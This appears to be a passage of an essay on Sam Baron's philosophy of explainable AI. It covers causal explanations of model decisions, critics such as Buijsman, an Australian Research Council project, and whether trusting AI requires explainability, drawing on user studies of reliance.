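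The first list is the hard part. A model with six inputs has 63 groups to check, counting single inputs as groups, and a model with 20 inputs has over a million. Each group also has many possible combinations of values, and Baron's procedure goes through them until one flips the decision or none are left. With an opaque model, there is no obvious way to be sure that an untried combination would make no difference. Baron admits that someone still needs to show the computation is feasible. Baron also proposes putting the list in a searchable database, to address the worry that it would be too long for anyone to read. That seems reasonable for someone like Alex, who knows what to look for.

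Another problem is that Baron's definition of part of a cause seems too broad. Baron says that an input is part of a cause if it isn't a cause on its own but is one in conjunction with other inputs. Sara's suburb plays no role in the illustrative rule, but if she earned 4k more and lived in Carlton, the model would approve her. Income and suburb together therefore count as a cause, and suburb seems to count as part of it. The same reasoning applies to any input, so Alex would find race on his list even if the model ignored it. Baron probably didn't intend this, because their sample list includes inputs only in particular combinations, but the procedure doesn't prevent it.

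Other definitions of causation have a minimality condition, which removes anything inessential from a cause. Without one, according to *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing. Baron could add such a condition, but it would have to apply to specific changes. Suppose the bank requires an income of 62k from white applicants and 64k from everyone else, and that Alex, who is not white, earns 60k. Changing his race alone would not get him the loan, but changing his race and adding 2k to his income would. Income is already a cause on its own, because another 4k would be enough. A condition that removed any group of factors containing a smaller cause would therefore discard the combination of race and income, and the bank would appear to have done nothing wrong. A condition applied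 to specific changes would keep both on the list, because neither the change of race nor the extra 2k is enough without the other.

Baron also considers the problem that some inputs may depend on each other. Baron suggests grouping such inputs together, and putting all the inputs in one group if each depends on the others. Baron says the test would still work in that extreme case, but Sara would learn only that something on her form made a difference. The extreme case may not arise, because even if people with higher incomes tend to have higher savings, anyone with access to the model can still change one number without changing the other.

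### Can a mathematical object have causes?

Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, rejects the idea that a model's inputs cause its outputs. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (2026), he argues that training fits a mathematical function to data, and that XAI is about how this function behaves. He thinks software in general is also abstract, because the same program can run on many machines and isn't identical to what happens on any one of them. Strictly speaking, then, the causes and effects are on the computer's chips rather than in the model.

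Buijsman still thinks that outputs depend on inputs, and he explains how by using the theory of explanation in pure mathematics that Baron, Colyvan and Ripley published in 2020. That theory judges a counterfactual by the situations closest to the actual one, as the standard theory does, but it also allows impossible situations and so can cover mathematics. Baron's earlier work therefore provides a way to make sense of XAI without the causes that Baron looks for in later work.

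This leaves a problem about direction, because people explain a model's output by its input and not the other way round, but mathematical equations work in both directions. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley answer that an input settles the output, whereas many different inputs could lead to the same output. Buijsman doesn't think this is enough, because methods like Wachter and colleagues' are designed to start from a desired output and find the one closest input that produces it. He relies instead on the order of the steps, since any computer running the model has to process the input before it reaches the output.

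But that order belongs to the physical computer, so Buijsman's solution relies on the causes he set aside. Sara is also complaining about a decision that a particular computer produced on a particular day, and such events have causes. Baron must mean the running program when they talk about a model, because they accept in the same paper that mathematical objects can't cause anything. But Buijsman agrees that the running program and the abstract model give the same answers unless there is a bug or a malfunction, so in practice Sara would get the same two lists either way.

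### From forms to language models

Baron's examples all involve forms with a fixed set of boxes, whereas language models take free text. A prompt of 100 words has more than 10³⁰ groups of words to check, and each word has thousands of possible replacements. The output is usually text as well, so someone has to decide what would count as a different answer. It can also vary from one run to the next. Woodward's definition covers this variation because it counts a change in probability as an effect, but almost any rewording will shift the probabilities a little. A complete list of causes might then include nearly every word in the prompt, which would explain very little.

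Testing for one suspected cause is much easier. If a language model sorts job applications, an investigator can change an applicant's name and pronouns, leave everything else alone, and run the model many times to see whether it rejects the application more or less often. Baron's groups help here because all the words that reveal the applicant's sex can count as one variable. But somebody has to think of that variable first, so investigators may miss causes they didn't suspect.

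This suggests starting from what a particular person wants to know. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes explanation as an activity that has a goal and depends on its context. Baron's two lists already serve different goals, but the first is supposed to be complete whatever the applicant asks. For a language model, it would probably be better to give up completeness and make it easy for people to test their own suspicions.

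### The Australian Research Council project

Baron was preparing a bid to develop the interventionist approach when they wrote their 2024 CV. The ARC has since awarded the project A$573,060, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Among Recent Discovery Grant Winners* (2025). The project is meant to produce new ways of explaining AI decisions, and to help governments use AI effectively while protecting individuals. Its summary mentions the philosophical objection to counterfactual explanations, but not Baron's finding that such explanations always provide some causal information.

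Baron leads the project with two colleagues at Melbourne, the psychologist Piers Howe and the computer scientist Liz Sonenberg. Daily Nous also lists Kate Lynch, James Norton, Finnur Dellsén, Sander Beckers, Emily Sullivan and Rach Cosker-Rowland. Beckers could be especially useful, having already worked out a formal definition of causation for XAI that includes a minimality condition. Baron notes in his 2023 paper that Beckers mostly looks for causes in the world that a model represents, whereas Baron looks for them in the model.

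The team plans to compare counterfactual and interventionist explanations in surveys on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Participants will rate AI outputs for helpfulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and understandability, according to the University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI*. The university's data specialists are helping with the study design and statistics. The university did not announce any results with these plans.

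Ratings like these could show which explanations people prefer, but not which ones they understand. In 2023, Baron distinguished real understanding from the feeling of understanding. On Baron's account, someone who really understands a decision can draw accurate conclusions about similar cases. The surveys could test for this by showing participants an explanation of Sara's refusal and then asking what the model would do with a different application.

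## Whether trust in AI requires explainability

In *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), published in Philosophy & Technology, Baron argues that the kinds of trust it makes sense to place in AI don't depend on explanations. He therefore rejects the common claim that AI must be explainable because nobody could trust it otherwise. People may still need explanations for other purposes, such as contesting a decision.

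### Reliance, moderate trust and strong trust

Baron distinguishes seven notions of trust and groups them as moderate or strong. Baron went through the main ones in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview with David Rutledge on ABC's *The Philosopher's Zone*.

The argument starts with reliance, which is only a willingness to use something in the expectation that it will work. Someone who climbs a ladder relies on it not to collapse. Reliance is reasonable if there is good evidence that the thing works, and for an AI system that evidence can come from its outputs alone, without anyone looking inside it. Researchers can check a diagnostic system by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have. They can repeat the comparison in America, Australia and Europe to see whether the accuracy holds.

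Moderate trust adds an attitude to reliance. On one account, which C. Thi Nguyen defended in *Trust as an unquestioning attitude* (2022), people who trust a thing use it without constantly asking whether they should. Baron thinks people can partly choose this attitude and often have a practical reason to, since constant checking gets in the way of using the thing. A good track record is enough to make the attitude reasonable. Few people know in detail how most of their technology works, and Baron doesn't think AI is different in this respect.

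Another moderate account treats trust as granting discretionary authority. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, applies it to clinicians who give an AI system authority over medical questions. Baron compares this grant to giving a lawyer power of attorney. People who hand over authority predict that the system will do its job and think that it ought to, much as a driver expects a car under warranty to run as the manufacturer promised. If the car breaks down, the driver can blame the manufacturer but would be mistaken to feel betrayed by the car.

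Strong trust involves expecting goodwill or moral commitment. Someone who asks a friend to feed the cat, for example, may want the friend to feel obliged to do it, and not just to turn up. Annette Baier, whose work Baron cites, likewise thought that trusting people means relying on their goodwill and not merely on their "dependable habits" (quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, 2025). Knowing whether a friend acts out of goodwill requires knowing something about why they act, so Baron accepts that strong trust plausibly requires an explanation. But Baron argues that present AI systems don't have the kind of mind that could have goodwill or moral commitments, so strong trust in them is a mistake.

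Baron concludes that explainability isn't necessary for the trust in AI that matters. The argument depends on the claims that a good record is enough for reliance and moderate trust, and that no other kind of trust suits AI. It doesn't depend on the claim that strong trust needs an explanation, since if strong trust never suits AI, its requirements don't matter. This helps Baron, because explainable AI mostly offers a different kind of explanation from the one strong trust would need. People judge their friends' motives without knowing anything about their neurons, and a list of the inputs that changed a model's output wouldn't reveal any motives.

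Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on research that gives some reason to doubt the claim that no other kind of trust suits AI. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use words related to trust, and found that people care about both performance (whether something is reliable and capable) and morality (whether it is sincere and ethical). With machines, people mostly care about performance, but Wood thinks morality can matter too. One weapon system might hit enemy vehicles very reliably but take no account of nearby civilians, while another might strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. An army could reasonably have more moral trust in the restrained system without supposing that it has a conscience.

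This seems to fall between Baron's moderate and strong trust. It may not need an explanation either, since testers could stage targets with and without civilians and count the strikes. But they would have to think to test for civilians, because a record of hits alone would make the more dangerous system look better.

### The alien recipe device

Rutledge objected that although Baron can't explain his car, somebody can, and perhaps that is why it is reasonable for him to rely on it. Baron replied with a thought experiment. Suppose you find an alien object in a field, and it is very good at recommending recipes you like, but nobody can explain it, even in principle. Baron thinks it is perfectly fine to rely on the object once you have used it for long enough. Relying on it would be easier if someone could explain it, but he doesn't think this is required.

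This is convincing for recipes, because a bad dinner is a small loss and the cook finds out straight away. The cook can also read the recipe first and leave out any poisonous ingredients, whereas a patient usually can't check a diagnosis just by reading it.

The case is harder if errors are rare and serious. Suppose you suspect that one recipe in 10,000 is fatal in a way no cook could spot. If each recipe has the same independent chance p of being fatal, the chance that n recipes in a row are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the suspected rate, you would have about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 recipes, so doing so would hardly count against your suspicion. The chance of survival falls below 5% only after about 30,000 recipes, which would take 27 years at three meals a day. Many users together could try that many sooner, but if the suspicion were right, about three of them would die.

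The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, trained a model to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of computer-generated animals. The model was right 90% of the time on new pictures like those it had been trained on, but only 69% of the time when Johnson put the animals in more extreme positions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, mentions that Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway, a situation few testers would have thought to try.

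Baron can partly answer this, because they want a system to be accurate across very different cases and not just on average. And Johnson found the drop in accuracy without an explanation of the model. But someone has to choose which cases to test, and knowing how the system works helps a great deal with that choice.

Other defenders of opaque systems, such as Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, think that a reliable system must both do well in tests and make sense in light of what experts know. Buijsman's example is a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. Even if it did well in tests, it would fail their standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality. Applying this standard requires an understanding of the subject but not an explanation of the model.

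The device may also be less mysterious than Baron suggests. Its owner could change one stated preference at a time and see which changes alter the recipe. By the standards of Baron's 2023 paper, this would reveal some of the causes of the recommendation, even if the device's inner workings remained unknown.

Baron needs only one case of reasonable reliance without explanation to show that explanation isn't strictly necessary, and the recipe device is a good one. But a hospital needs to know whether an AI system's track record is good enough for its own patients. It may not be if the errors that matter are too rare to show up in testing, or if the patients are unlike earlier ones.

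### Fan's objection and Robertson's defence

Ning Fan replied to Baron in the same journal with *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that opaque AI systems are not appropriate objects of trust. Robertson sides with Baron and argues that the case for trusting unexplainable systems on sound inductive evidence from their past performance is stronger than Fan thinks.

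Fan's title is about trustworthiness, which isn't the same as reasonable trust. If a bridge has stood for 50 years but has a hidden crack, drivers have good reason to trust it even though it isn't trustworthy. Fan could therefore grant that a good record makes it reasonable to trust an opaque system and still deny that the system deserves that trust. But the bridge is untrustworthy because it is cracked, not because the crack is hidden, and a sound bridge would be trustworthy even if nobody ever inspected it. Fan still needs some further reason to think that opacity is itself a defect.

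An objection to opacity as such would also seem to apply to people, since nobody can explain in detail how a brain reaches a decision. People can give their reasons, but only imperfectly. Alex London, whose work Buijsman discusses, points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked. London concludes that putting explainability ahead of accuracy in such areas would harm patients.

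Pritchard objects to trusting AI on different grounds. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, he argues that generative AI is an unsafe source of information, so trusting it doesn't lead to knowledge. Philosophers usually call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false. This is a serious objection to trusting a chatbot that makes things up, but it doesn't show that trust requires explanations, because a transparent system can be unsafe too.

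### Trusting without asking questions

Buijsman raises a problem that seems more damaging to Baron's account of moderate trust. Defenders of opaque AI often argue that accurate systems lead to better results. Buijsman replies, with several examples, that the results also depend on the people who use the systems.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time spent less time on the task, made fewer clicks and did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time. If a good record makes an unquestioning attitude reasonable, the recruiters with the better system had more reason to adopt one. Yet they seem to have done worse because they stopped paying attention.

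People can also question a system too much. Max Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to spot deceptive hotel reviews, then showed them the answers of an AI system that was 86% accurate. Participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, so they got only 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% in a control group without the system's help. In an experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. A system's track record can't do much to justify people's trust if they barely adjust their trust to it.

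Baron could reply that these people trusted badly, which doesn't show that trusting well requires an explanation. The recruiters might have done better with a more detailed record of where their system tended to go wrong. Buijsman doesn't claim that explanations would solve the problem either, since he thinks current ones typically fall short. He would rather give AI roles that let people explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. For example, a radiologist might let AI pick out scans for a second look, then diagnose from what is visible on them.

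### Explanations and stakes in medicine

In *Explainable AI and stakes in medicine*, Baron, Latham and Varga (2025) ran a user study on explanations and stakes in medical AI. Johnson cites the study when noting the lack of research on how stakes affect decisions made with AI.

A user study can show whether explanations make people trust a system more. In the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, four of the seven studies of medical imaging found that they did. But Baron's argument is about whether trust is appropriate, which people's attitudes can't settle. Even if every patient trusted a system more after an explanation, Baron could still say that the explanation was helpful but not necessary.

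Experiments that record whether the AI was right are better evidence of whether trust is appropriate. Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. DHInsights, a health technology site, reports a similar result for people without medical training. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% if a language model explained the answer and by 14.6% if they saw the answer alone. In both cases, the explanations seem to have made people rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong.

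Higher stakes don't necessarily make people better at catching an AI's mistakes either. Johnson told some participants that the invented bone disease was life-threatening and offered them a larger bonus for accuracy. These participants took longer over their decisions than those with less at stake, but were less likely to reject the AI's wrong answers.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a small study of ten sonographers, fits Baron's view better. An AI system's predictions cut the sonographers' average error in estimating the age of a fetus from 23.5 days to 15.7, and explanations brought no significant further improvement. None of these experiments tested whether explanations help engineers find a system's faults before anyone uses it, which may be a better use for explanations than reassuring doctors.

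### Government policy and the people behind AI

Baron's view bears on the Australian government's September 2024 policy for the responsible use of AI in government. Baron told ABC that the government sees low public trust as slowing the use of AI and recommends explainability to raise that trust. Baron thought the government was probably right to want to use AI in many cases, since AI does some things better than people, but found it interesting that the government recommends explaining systems that nobody can currently explain.

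Rutledge pointed out that the policy asks agencies to explain their use of AI, not the AI itself. Baron doubted that agencies could do one without the other. If officials use an opaque system to calculate a welfare debt, they can only tell the person that the AI came up with it, which doesn't help the person challenge it. If Baron is right, the government has a good reason to ask for explanations, but it is that people need to contest decisions, not that they need to trust AI.

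Baron said that AI is opaque because, although engineers know how these systems are built and trained, they don't know how information passes through anything so large. Baron put the number of artificial neurons in ChatGPT at 175 billion, more than a human brain has, but that is the number of parameters in GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Most parameters are strengths of connections between artificial neurons, so the better comparison is with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Baron's basic point doesn't depend on the comparison. As Buijsman explains, engineers can inspect every operation a model performs, but there are too many to survey, and any single calculation is hard to interpret.

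Rutledge also suggested that strong trust might be appropriate after all, because there are people behind every AI system. Baron agreed that we can trust designers to act in good faith and officials to act morally, but said we are then trusting the people and not the AI, as with any new technology. von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, had already proposed making the whole social and technical setting trustworthy, not just the machine. Nickel similarly emphasises the commitments AI practitioners take on when they invite clinicians to trust a system, and tries to avoid saying that anyone trusts the system itself.

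This makes it less clear that moderate trust in AI is more than relying on a machine and trusting its makers. If it is no more than that, explanation matters again, because on Baron's account strong trust in people depends on understanding why they act. A patient would want to know why a company built its system as it did and whose interests it had in mind. But the company could answer those questions without explaining how the model works.

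In the interview, Rutledge worried that people who get used to opaque AI might become more willing to accept opaque government. Baron was inclined to think instead that people are prepared to accept opaque AI because they already put up with government and corporate decisions they don't understand. Baron conceded that this tolerance gets people into trouble. Society might be morally better off, they said, if it insisted on understanding complex systems before relying on them, even at some loss of efficiency, and the government may have had something like this in mind.

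The concession is compatible with Baron's paper, because a choice can be reasonable for each person and still be bad for everyone collectively. A patient choosing between an accurate opaque system and a less accurate one that doctors can explain has a good reason to choose accuracy. If every hospital makes the same choice, there may eventually be few doctors left who can tell when the system starts to go wrong.
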